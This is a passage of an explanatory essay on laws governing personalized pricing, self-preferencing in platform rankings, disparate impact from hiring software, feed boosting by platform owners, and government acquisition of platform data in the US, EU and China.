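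| New York State, One Fair Price Act, unsigned | Much the same as New York City, and collecting data for the purpose | Uniform, disclosed discounts; insurance and credit | Up to $5,000, then $20,000; attorney general |

The Future of Privacy Forum gives 1 February 2027 for Connecticut, probably from the first of several acts that the state passed on the subject in 2026. Greenberg Traurig's date comes from the latest act. New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on 4 June 2026, and at the start of December its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. The New York City Council passed its law on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has said he will sign it, and it becomes law unless he vetoes it. Seattle's council passed its ordinance by 7 votes to 2 on 22 September and sent it to Mayor Katie Wilson, who had campaigned for it. The ordinance bars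 grocers from setting prices using data such as web browsing history, location and conversations with chatbots, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle City Council passes ban on AI grocery 'surveillance pricing'*.

All these laws apply only when a seller uses personal data, so prices that a shop assigns at random would probably be legal under them. The Instacart test is the best-documented case that supporters cite, yet most of what it found would fall outside the laws it helped bring about. A seller might still break the broader laws if it used a customer's account to decide which price she saw.

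Maryland's law has another gap, because it forbids only higher prices. The shop described earlier, with two buyers who would pay 10 and four who would pay 4, could set a list price of 10 and send the four a coupon for 6 off. It would earn 36 and leave the buyers nothing, as with personal prices, though nobody would pay more than the list price. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, made this argument to GeekWire when industry groups asked Seattle to forbid only increases. New Jersey closes the gap by covering decreases as well as increases, and by allowing discounts only on public terms.

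Few of these laws would help the woman with the air ticket. The laws in Maryland, New Jersey and Seattle apply to groceries. New York City's ban covers services, and Connecticut will require a label on her fare if the platform raised it using her data. But a 1978 federal law bars states and cities from regulating airlines' prices, and the platform would argue that the law protects it too. If courts agreed, she would depend on the US Department of Transportation, which polices unfair practices by airlines and ticket agents.

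A label might have helped her a little. New York's reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", whether the data raised the price or lowered it. Connecticut's states that the price "WAS INCREASED", which would have given her a better reason to look elsewhere. Neither shows the ordinary fare. Since May 2022, the European Union has required online sellers to tell buyers when an automated decision has personalized a price, but that rule doesn't require them to show the ordinary price either.

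The FTC wants something similar for the whole United States, but it says it lacks the power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. It reasons in *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) that buyers in many markets expect the price they see to be the price everyone sees, so a seller that hides the difference may be deceiving them. Sellers would have to disclose that a price is personal, how they arrived at it and what types of data they used, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). That would make it easier to judge whether a price is fair, though few people will read these explanations for everyday purchases.

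Disclosure rules are also more likely than bans to survive in American courts. New York's labeling requirement survived a challenge from the National Retail Federation, which argued that it violated freedom of speech. In another case, a court blocked the state's ban on algorithmic rent-setting and treated pricing recommendations as commercial speech. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz thinks that parts of New York City's law, including the ban on advertising personalized offers, are open to the same free-speech objection.

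Shoppers may also struggle to prove what they lost. New Jersey's is the first of these laws to let them sue, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear how a court would calculate their loss. A court would have to decide what the shop would have charged if it had known nothing about any of its customers. In the first of the two markets, that single price would have been 4, so a buyer charged a personal price of 10 has lost 6. In the second, the single price would also have been 10, so she has lost nothing.

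### Coupons for some loyalty-card holders

Suppose a supermarket's app gives one member $3 off coffee because her purchases suggest that she has started buying it elsewhere. Her neighbour, also a member, buys the same coffee every week at full price. Grocers are more likely to personalize prices through discounts like this than on the shelf. GeekWire reports that nobody has yet shown electronic shelf labels displaying individual prices, but that Kroger and Albertsons send individual digital coupons to their members.

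Maryland would allow the coupon, because its law exempts loyalty benefits and offers meant to keep customers. Connecticut would too, if the shop prominently posted the discount and its terms. New Jersey requires uniform terms for members, so the shop would probably have to publish a rule, such as $3 off for anyone who hasn't bought coffee for a month, and apply it to everyone. Seattle's August bill would let a shop use a member's purchase history if the shop disclosed the criteria.

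New York City would allow the coupon if the shop relied only on what the customer had bought there, but not if it also used a data broker's estimate of her income. She could also ask what data the shop had considered and how it had used them. The One Fair Price Act looks strictest. Greenberg Traurig thinks it would let most businesses offer members only uniform benefits, with some room for purchase history.

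The exemption matters because nearly every shopper is a member. Kroger told investors that 95% of its transactions involve a loyalty card, according to *Tell the Seattle City Council*, a campaign page from the grocery workers' union UFCW 3000. The union argues that excluding loyalty schemes altogether would be a loophole. Consumer Reports found in 2025 that Kroger builds profiles of members that include guesses about their income, education and family size. One shopper who asked for her profile received 62 pages.

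Shops reply that the bans will make groceries more expensive. The trade group NetChoice (2026) told New York City's council that the council's bill would cover everyday personalized discounts, and other industry groups predict that shops will stop offering even legal discounts for fear of being sued. The Northwest Grocery Retail Association objects that Seattle's rule favours people who can afford a paid membership, such as DoorDash's at $10 a month. New York City's exemption largely addresses this objection, because customers can get discounts based on their purchases without being members.

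If a shop must keep purchase records separate from other data, it can't use outside sources to guess a customer's income or illness. It can still set personal prices, because the neighbour's own purchases are enough to show that she will pay full price for coffee. Making the shop publish its criteria helps her more, since she can see the offer and change her behaviour to get it. Some discounts would disappear under such a rule, and how much buyers lose depends on the product. Most people buy milk at the ordinary price, so milk resembles the first market, where the use of data only takes money from buyers. A gym membership or a software subscription is closer to the second, where a personal discount may bring in someone who would otherwise go without. This is a reason to be stricter with groceries, as most of the new laws are.

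### China's rule against unreasonable differences

Chinese consumers complain of platforms "killing regulars with big data", or charging loyal customers more than new ones. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires companies that use personal information for automated decisions to be transparent and reach fair results. It forbids unreasonable differences in price or other terms. The law covers every industry, so it would apply to air tickets, unlike the American grocery laws. A serious violation can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

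Later Chinese rules are more specific. Since March 2022, rules on recommendation algorithms have forbidden sellers to use algorithms to set unreasonably different prices based on consumers' preferences and buying habits. Consumer protection regulations of July 2024 forbid sellers to charge different prices for the same product or service under the same conditions without the consumer's knowledge. In December 2025, three agencies issued the Rules on Internet Platform Pricing Behaviour, which took effect in April 2026 and apply that ban to platforms that use data on how much people are willing or able to pay.

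The word "unreasonable" and the condition about the consumer's knowledge set separate requirements. A platform that charged the grieving woman double could still be acting unreasonably even if it gave her clear notice. China's 2021 competition guidelines, which concern dominant platforms, suggest what officials consider reasonable. They allow limited offers to new users and random offers under fair rules. The coffee coupon would therefore probably pass if the shop published its terms, and a price test like Instacart's might too.

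Public penalties for personalized prices seem to be rare. In the best-known case, decided in July 2021 before Article 24 took effect, a court in Shaoxing found that the travel company Ctrip had charged a top-tier member 2,889 yuan for a hotel room that cost 1,377 yuan at the hotel. It ordered Ctrip to refund the difference and pay her an additional three times that amount. The court treated this as fraud, partly because Ctrip had promised members better prices, so it did not have to decide whether an algorithm had singled her out. The ride-hailing company Didi was fined about 8 billion yuan in 2022 for illegally handling data, not for its fares. In November 2024 Chinese agencies began a campaign against abuses of algorithms, including unfair price differences, but it relied heavily on platforms checking themselves.

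### Whether the laws have changed prices

No published study seems to have measured the effect of any of these laws on what people pay. New York's label requirement is the only American measure to have been in force for a full year. Maryland's ban is two months old, and the others have yet to start. Seattle council staff wrote that it was "difficult to ascertain" whether limiting personal discounts would raise costs for consumers overall. The clearest change in a company's behaviour so far came when Instacart ended its tests, after bad publicity and before any American ban had taken effect.

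Maryland offers the first good chance to find out. Researchers could compare what shoppers pay at the same chains in Maryland and across the border in Virginia, before and after October 2026. They would need the prices after coupons, because shelf prices don't include personalized discounts. Loyalty-card records contain those prices, but the grocers own them.

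## Unequal treatment by rankings and automated decisions

Software can also treat people unequally in ways that don't involve prices. It can put one shop's goods on the first page of search results and a competitor's on the fourth, or send one job application to a recruiter and reject another. People call both "algorithmic discrimination", but the victims and remedies differ. A platform that ranks its own goods above those of the businesses that depend on it distorts competition, but it can do much harm only if those businesses have no other good way to reach customers. An employer whose software rejects women more often than equally able men wrongs those women even if the employer has only twenty staff and no market power.

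### How a ranking steers buyers

In *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), the law professor Jens-Uwe Franck and the economist Martin Peitz say that a platform has recommendation power when it shapes what users see and consider, and businesses depend on it to reach those users. Ranking is not itself the problem, because sorting is part of the service a platform provides. A traveller, for example, would not want an unsorted list of every hotel in Paris.

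A simple ranking rule gives each offer the score

v − αp,

where v is the platform's estimate of what the offer is worth to the user, p is its price, and α is the weight the platform puts on price. Suppose hotel A is worth 100 to a traveller and costs 80, while hotel B is worth 90 and costs 60. If α is 0, A comes first. If α is 1, the platform ranks by what the traveller gains after paying, which is 20 from A and 30 from B, so B comes first. Franck and Peitz show that α is 1 if the platform cares only about buyers and 0 if it cares equally about buyers and sellers. By the same formula, a platform that cares more about sellers has a negative α, so raising the price moves an offer up the list.

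Now suppose the platform owns hotel A and adds 15 to its score. A gets 35 and B gets 30, so the traveller sees A first. If she books it, she ends up 10 worse off, and B loses a customer despite making the better offer.

It is hard to measure how many users take whatever a platform shows them first. Pires et al. (2025), in *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, cite research that recommendations influence about 80% of what people stream on Netflix, and a 2013 McKinsey estimate that they generated 35% of Amazon's sales. Both figures are old, and they probably overstate the platforms' power to steer choices, because some users would have found the same film or product anyway.

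Franck and Peitz distinguish two kinds of harm. Foreclosure weakens rivals, for example when a platform demotes hotels that offer lower prices on their own websites. Exploitation takes more from users who stay on the platform, for example when it makes its unpaid results worse so that businesses have to buy advertisements. Self-preferencing, or ranking one's own products above those of rivals, can cause either harm, but a platform can also cause both without favouring its own products.

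A gap in the ranking doesn't prove harm, because businesses respond to the ranking rule. Hotel B could get back to first place by cutting its price below 55, and the traveller would then gain more than 35, compared with 30 under the unbiased ranking. A study that held prices fixed would miss this and show a loss of 10 from the bias. But if B can't afford that price and closes, the traveller's loss is permanent, and A has less reason to keep its price low. To tell these cases apart, an authority needs data on sellers' behaviour over time as well as a screenshot of the results page.

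### Google Shopping and the 2026 fine

The European Commission began investigating how Google ranked price-comparison sites in November 2010. In June 2017 it decided that Google had abused its dominance in search and fined the company €2.42 billion. Google showed its own comparison service in a prominent box at or near the top of the page, while its algorithms pushed rival services down. On average, the highest-placed rival appeared on page four. The Commission found that about 95% of clicks on ordinary results went to the first page, and about 1% to the first result on the second page. After some of the demotions, traffic to certain rivals fell suddenly by 85% in the United Kingdom and by up to 92% in Germany. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024.

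The court did not say that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own products (self-preferencing), so each new case under the abuse rules needs its own evidence of harm. In this case, the court relied on circumstances including how few users look past the first results and how hard it was for rivals to replace the traffic they got from Google. Motta (2022), in *Self-preferencing and foreclosure in digital markets*, treats such cases as a company shutting rivals out of a market related to the one it dominates. Colangelo (2022), in *Antitrust Unchained*, criticises the EU's approach and describes whether self-preferencing is inherently anticompetitive as perhaps the core question for digital markets.

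The Digital Markets Act spares the Commission that work by banning gatekeepers outright from ranking their own services more favourably than those of others. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for giving its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence than those of third parties (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The fine came about 28 months after the investigation opened, compared with more than six and a half years for the Shopping decision.

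The Commission fined Google another €430 million for its treatment of app developers. The Act entitles developers that sell through Google Play to tell customers, free of charge, about cheaper offers elsewhere and to direct them to those offers. The Commission found that Google restricted this, and that its fees for such sales were too high and applied for too long. The restriction is also a use of recommendation power, because it keeps customers from finding a way around the platform.

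Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the result "product degradation", as Fortune (2026) reports, and said the Act forces Google to remove features that Europeans like, such as instant prices. Travellers may indeed be glad to see live room prices at the top of the page, whoever supplies them. Because the Act doesn't ask the Commission to weigh that benefit against the harm to rivals, the ban will sometimes forbid a ranking that helped users. But the Commission told Google to treat rivals fairly, so Google could keep the box if it opened it to other suppliers on equal terms. The ban makes most sense for a search engine, because businesses have few other ways to reach its users.

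Before the decision, Google had begun testing changes to how it displays its own services, and the Commission described some of them as substantial progress. The two sides are still discussing how the rule applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google's search engine. Bias could matter more there, since an answer that recommends one hotel doesn't show rivals lower down, as a ranked list would.

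### China's rules on algorithmic power

Chen Canqi (2023), a legal scholar at Xiangtan University, uses the wider term "algorithmic power" in an article on how platforms abuse it. She traces this power to a platform's technology, its data and user base, and its capital. She lists abuses against businesses, including self-preferencing, blocking links to competitors, and forcing merchants to choose one platform. She argues that the law should regulate the platform more than the algorithm. A platform's algorithm carries out choices the company made, so the company can't escape responsibility by calling the technology neutral. The same reasoning applies to an employer who says that the software made the decision.

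The provision on algorithms in China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers only conduct that the law already forbids, so it doesn't make self-preferencing unlawful in itself. The market regulator's 2022 draft rules on abuse of dominance had a separate article on self-preferencing by platforms, but the final 2023 rules left it out. An authority therefore has to treat the conduct as a more general kind of abuse, such as unjustified differences in treatment. Since 2019, the E-Commerce Law has also forbidden platforms, whether or not they are dominant, to impose unreasonable restrictions or fees on merchants.

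Chen thinks China should impose duties on gatekeepers as the EU has done, let authorities examine large platforms' source code and training data, and give individuals more rights against automated decisions. The duties and inspections would help merchants most. A right to an explanation helps a user who wants to know why she saw a product, but a merchant whose products appear on the fourth page of results needs to know which products appeared on the first page and why.

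### Unequal treatment and unequal results

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as a program would if it subtracted points from women's applications. Disparate impact means disadvantaging one group through a rule that never mentions the trait and that the employer can't justify. The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in general tests for jobs that people without them did well, which kept out far more Black workers than white ones. EU law has similar concepts, called direct and indirect discrimination.

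Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for jobs at a company. Its software knows nobody's sex, but it marks people down for gaps in their employment, which more of the women have because they took time off to raise children. It passes 180 men, or 30%, and 72 women, or 18%. The ratio of the two selection rates is

0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6.

Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio of pass rates below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. This rule of thumb misleads when numbers are small. If three of ten men and two of ten women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but the rates would be equal if one more woman had passed. The gap here, by contrast, is more than four standard deviations from what chance would produce, and courts usually regard two or three as enough.

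The company can still win if it shows that an unbroken work history is related to the job and necessary for the business. The women then win only if they identify another test that serves the company equally well and produces a smaller gap. For example, a short work sample might pick equally good staff and pass 162 men and 90 women. The same number of people would pass as before, but the ratio would rise to 0.83.

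Machine learning makes disparate treatment harder to distinguish from disparate impact. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", though no one had told it to. The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Chen gives the similar example of a university whose software, trained on past admissions, repeats the bias of earlier admissions officers. An applicant marked down for having captained a women's chess team has suffered something very close to disparate treatment, even if nobody intended it.

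### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried to make companies look for such gaps before anybody sued. Its first AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), would have required developers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Companies using the systems would have had to run a risk programme, assess the systems' effects every year and report discrimination to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Legislators delayed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes, and then repealed the law before it took effect.

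Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to stop Colorado's AI law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI claims building an AI model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data to suit the state's views. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that a duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In a passage quoted by the law firm Proskauer, the department reasoned that the law effectively required companies to use race, sex and religion when they build and run their models.

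The work sample example suggests that the government's argument goes too far. The company had to record applicants' sex to calculate the two selection rates, but it scored nobody by sex, and the better test would have been worth choosing anyway. The argument is stronger against a company that changes a test after seeing who passed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. A company would therefore be legally safer if it tried out several tests before using any on real applicants.

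Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's earlier AI law. From 1 January 2027, it applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A company must tell people that it uses software to influence such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days. That person can then ask to correct wrong data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, to have the decision reviewed by a trained person with the authority to overturn it. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) points out that the new law drops the duty of care against discrimination, along with the requirements for a risk programme, yearly assessments and reports to the attorney general.

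The new duties help a person whose file contains a mistake, but they do little about disparate impact. In the example, the 328 rejected women would each get a letter saying that software had assessed their work history. Every letter could be accurate, and a reviewer could reasonably confirm many of the rejections, without anyone learning that 30% of the men but only 18% of the women had passed. Only the company, or somebody with access to its records, can calculate these rates. The old law would have made the companies that hold the data responsible for looking for such disparities.

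Two parts of the new law still help people who sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. Courts must divide the blame between the developer of the software and the company that used it. Contracts in which one of them promises to pay for the other's discrimination are void, except where they protect a developer whose customer used the software in a way the developer never intended. These rules should give developers more reason to test their products. But only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation.

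Enforcement may also begin later than the law's start date. Colorado adopted the detailed rules in late November, and xAI then had 28 days to ask a court to block the law. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), if xAI does so, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on the request.

### Washington, Brussels and the Workday case

A year earlier, in April 2025, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, then decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into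 employment law in 1991 and the order can't repeal a statute. But they have lost the help of an agency that could demand an employer's hiring records without a lawsuit.

The EU postponed its rules but did not repeal them. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems, including those that sort job applications, must check their training data for bias. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the EU's agreement in May to delay the Act as one sign of the worry about overregulation that led Colorado to rewrite its law. Indirect discrimination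 is still illegal in the EU, but developers have no specific duty under the Act to look for it until the postponed rules apply.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows what private plaintiffs can do without these laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's recruiting software and that all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours and at night. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, and Workday answered that the employers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead, because Workday might count as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed him to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications during the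 relevant period.

Neither ruling decides whether the software disadvantages older people. To prove that it does, the plaintiffs need selection rates by age, and Workday may argue that employers configure its tools so differently that there is no single rate to measure. The ruling on agency matters even if Mobley loses, because it lets people sue the company that holds the data. It matters more when many employers use the same product, because an applicant turned down by one biased manager can try another company, but she may face the same bias there if both companies use the same software.

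### A feed that favours its owner

The owner of a social network can have its feed adjusted so that his own posts reach more people. In *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* (2023), the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter, now X, did this after Musk's post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. According to the newsletter, engineers multiplied the score of Musk's posts by 1,000. *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, 2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after 13 July 2024, when he endorsed Donald Trump. A gunman tried to kill Trump the same day, so some of the increase may reflect the news. Researchers outside the company couldn't see whether anyone had changed the algorithm.

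A ranking algorithm can change users' political views, and turning it off doesn't necessarily reverse the change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. Moving the other way had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they left it. This also helps to explain why Guess, Malhotra and colleagues found no significant change in political attitudes when they switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election.

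Deliberate changes to a feed can also affect how people feel about their political opponents. In 2024 Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of about 1,250 volunteers for ten days. Increasing or reducing the amount of hostile partisan content they saw shifted their feelings about the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect on each person was small, but a platform's owner can make such changes for millions of people at once and keep them in place for years.

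None of these experiments isolates the effect of an owner's actions. The X experiment compared a whole algorithm with no algorithm, and before Musk bought Twitter, its researchers had found that the feed amplified mainstream right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries. Feeds can shift opinions, and there is credible reporting that Musk boosted his own posts, but nobody has measured how many opinions that boost changed.

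Neither meaning of algorithmic discrimination fits this case well. The owner has something like recommendation power, since he shapes what users see and politicians may need his platform to reach voters. But the rules on self-preferencing protect competing products, not opinions. The Commission also decided in October 2024 not to designate X a gatekeeper, because it wasn't an important way for businesses to reach customers. Competition law could apply if he demoted links to a rival network, but not if he only demoted political opponents. Discrimination law doesn't help them either, since US federal law generally doesn't stop private companies from discriminating by political opinion, and Colorado's new law expressly excludes search, product recommendations and content moderation.

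American constitutional law protects the platform's owner. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, and that a state can't interfere just to achieve a better balance of opinions. It left open whether the same applies to a feed that only responds to users' behaviour. An owner who deliberately promotes his politics may therefore have a stronger right to do so than one whose algorithm only responds to what users click. He would be at greater legal risk if the platform had told users that the feed showed them whatever interested them most, because secretly boosting his own posts could then count as deceiving consumers.

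The EU's Digital Services Act fits better. It requires platforms to state the main criteria their recommendations use, and the largest must also assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. The Commission has been investigating X since 2023 and asked it in January 2025 for internal documents on its recommendation system. That December it fined X €120 million for its misleading blue check marks, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to data, not for its feed. The duty about elections is vague, and a Commission that disliked an owner's politics could misuse it, but checking whether a platform disclosed a ranking multiplier is fairly easy.

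China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms come closest to a direct ban. They forbid providers from manipulating search rankings or trending lists, or over-recommending content, to influence public opinion. But they also require providers to promote "mainstream values", which in practice means those the government approves, so the rules limit providers' influence over what users see but not the government's.

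Newspaper owners have long promoted their own politics, and few people think the law should stop them. But their readers know whose paper they are buying, while someone scrolling through a feed may think a post is at the top because people like her enjoyed it. That is a reason to require a platform to disclose any boost for its owner, preferably on the posts themselves, because hardly anyone reads a platform's terms. A label would work less well on people who have already followed the accounts the algorithm showed them, because they would keep seeing those accounts even if the owner removed the boost.

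## Government use of data held by platforms

The owner of a social network can use what it knows about people to influence them. A government can obtain much of the same data, and it can also prosecute, deport or jail people. How well the law protects them often depends more on how the government obtains the data than on how sensitive the data are.

### Four ways to get the data

A government agency can compel a platform to hand over data it holds. In the United States, the strictest instrument is a warrant, which requires an officer to show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For some records, investigators need only a court order with a lower standard or a subpoena, which they can often issue without a judge. The platform at least knows about the demand and can challenge it in court.

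An agency can also buy the data from a broker without a warrant. Advisers to the US director of national intelligence conceded in a report released in 2023 that agencies could now buy information about nearly everyone that they could once have obtained, if at all, only by targeting a particular person.

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, and would cancel the visas of those it identified. Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied that the United States gives student visas for study, not for activism that disrupts universities. That September a federal judge in Boston found that the government had violated freedom of speech by singling out noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian views. His ruling concerned what officials did to the speakers and did not stop officials from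 reading their posts.

Finally, a government can merge records it already holds, such as tax returns and benefit claims. This requires no new data from platforms, but it can identify people in data the state has bought or scraped. A broker's file may list a phone only by a number, but if the phone spends every night at one address, tax records probably show whose it is. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records.

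### What changes when software can read every file

Until recently, staff numbers limited how governments could use this data. If a government held a file of 20,000 tokens on each of 340 million people, and an officer took an hour to read each file, reading them all would take 200,000 officers about a year. A model that costs $1 per million tokens could read them for $6.8 million. Older software could search the files for a name or a word, but a language model can answer a question about each person, such as whether she has helped someone cross the border illegally. It can also work out that a nickname in one database and an address in another belong to the same person.

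The answers may still be unreliable. If a share s of the population is planning an attack, and a model recognises a fraction r of the plotters and wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else, the share of flagged people who really are plotters is

rs/(rs + f(1 − s)).

If 3,000 of the 340 million people are plotters, and the model flags 99% of them along with one in a thousand innocent people, it will flag 2,970 plotters and about 340,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people on the list would then be plotters. The list would still help an agency decide whom to investigate further, but it would be disastrous if officers arrested people just for being on it.

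The Chinese legal scholar Yang Jian (2022) makes a more basic objection in an article on the social structure behind personal data protection. He writes that governments had many ways to act faster long before AI, and that one of the main purposes of law is to slow them down. The rule of law, he argues, depends on most people obeying without force, because they can understand the rules and decide for themselves. A state that could detect and punish every small offence would no longer need to rely on people's judgement.

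His objection is strong for minor offences and weaker for murder, where few people want the police to be slow. Supporters of automated searches can also argue that software is less intrusive than an officer, since it can check a million messages and show a person only the ten relevant ones. Fewer innocent people then have their messages read by a person, but the state has still searched every message, and it can change what it searches for at any time.

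### Purpose limitation and a health app

Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. In EU law, anyone who wants to reuse personal data without new consent or a specific law that allows it must show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The factors include the link between the two purposes, what the person could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, and how the reuse could affect that person.

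Suppose a woman who is in the United States unlawfully uses an app to manage her diabetes. The app records her blood sugar, medicines and clinic visits. Its developer sells the records to a broker, and immigration officers buy them to find out where she will be. The reuse fails on every factor because deportation has nothing to do with treating diabetes, she had no reason to expect her records to be used this way, medical records are among the most sensitive kinds of data, and she could lose her home.

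The officers can reasonably reply that they are enforcing laws Congress passed, perhaps against someone an immigration judge has ordered to leave. Her address is not a medical secret, and they could have asked her landlord for it. Witnesses, banks and employers give the police information they gathered for other reasons, and a rule against any new use of data would make most investigations impossible.

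When one agency passes data to another, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court asks whether the law could have allowed the second agency to collect the data afresh, by equally intrusive means, for its own purpose. An officer with good evidence that one named person had committed a crime could persuade a judge to order a diabetes app to hand over her records, but not every user's clinic visits so that the officer could look for undocumented immigrants. By this test, buying the whole file is wrong for the same reason that seizing it would be. Health officials who wanted the app's data to trace a contaminated batch of insulin would pass easily, so the test doesn't simply favour companies over governments.

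Purpose limitation, the rule that data may be used only for the purposes it was collected for, fails if a developer can define those purposes as widely as it likes. A line in an app's terms about sharing data with "partners" would cover almost anything. US federal law has no general purpose limitation rule for companies, and its medical privacy law covers doctors and insurers but not most apps. Since 2024, Washington State has at least required developers to get a user's separate signed permission before selling their health data.

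Courts also considered a similar dispute over Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2025 the Trump administration gave immigration officers access to Medicaid records, saying it wanted to ensure that only people entitled to benefits received them. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked this in the states that had sued. In December he ruled that federal statutes authorised sharing basic details such as addresses and immigration status, and he allowed the officers to have those but not medical information. The statutes he applied distinguish between kinds of data. Under purpose limitation, he would also have had to consider why patients gave the programme their addresses.

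### What American law protects after Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover information people voluntarily give to a third party, such as the cheques they give a bank or the numbers they dial through a phone company. This third-party doctrine would leave nearly everything on a platform open to the government. *Carpenter* (2018) made an exception for records of a phone's location over a long period, but it left open whether records of an hour or two would count, and whether the exception covered apps.

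The US Supreme Court settled both questions in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia, and video showed him apparently talking on a phone. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which is used to find out who was at a particular place. It required Google to produce anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. After officers had narrowed the list twice, Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data were too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to share them.

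The court rejected both arguments. Google's records placed a phone to within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes, far more precisely than the records in *Carpenter*, and could show which floor of a building it was on. Google also repeatedly pressed users to turn the service on, so the court did not regard turning it on as a real choice. The police may not look freely at the records, however short the period they cover.

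The vote was 6 to 3, but Justice Neil Gorsuch based his on the view that location history is the user's own property, according to Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026). The ruling's practical effect is smaller than its principle suggests, because the police did have a warrant, and the justices left lower courts to decide whether one that made Google search millions of users' records was specific enough. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the opinion would not change the outcome for Chatrie, as Fritze (2026) reports in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*. Google had meanwhile begun moving location history from its servers to users' phones, and it can't hand over or sell data it no longer holds.

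*Chatrie* did not decide whether an agency may buy data that it would need a warrant to demand. The court's official summary places the search at the point when officers "acquired" the data, which could include buying it. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, in a passage Reason quotes, describes police who "demand" it, which could exclude purchases. Agencies can argue that the seller is willing and that the user accepted the app's terms. But if Google's prompts did not give users a real choice, it's hard to see why accepting an app's terms would.

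Congress could bar agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. A newer bill, the Surveillance Accountability Act, would require probable cause before federal officers could access private digital data. It has been in a House committee since April 2026, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. Agencies may therefore still buy location records unless a court extends *Chatrie* to purchases.

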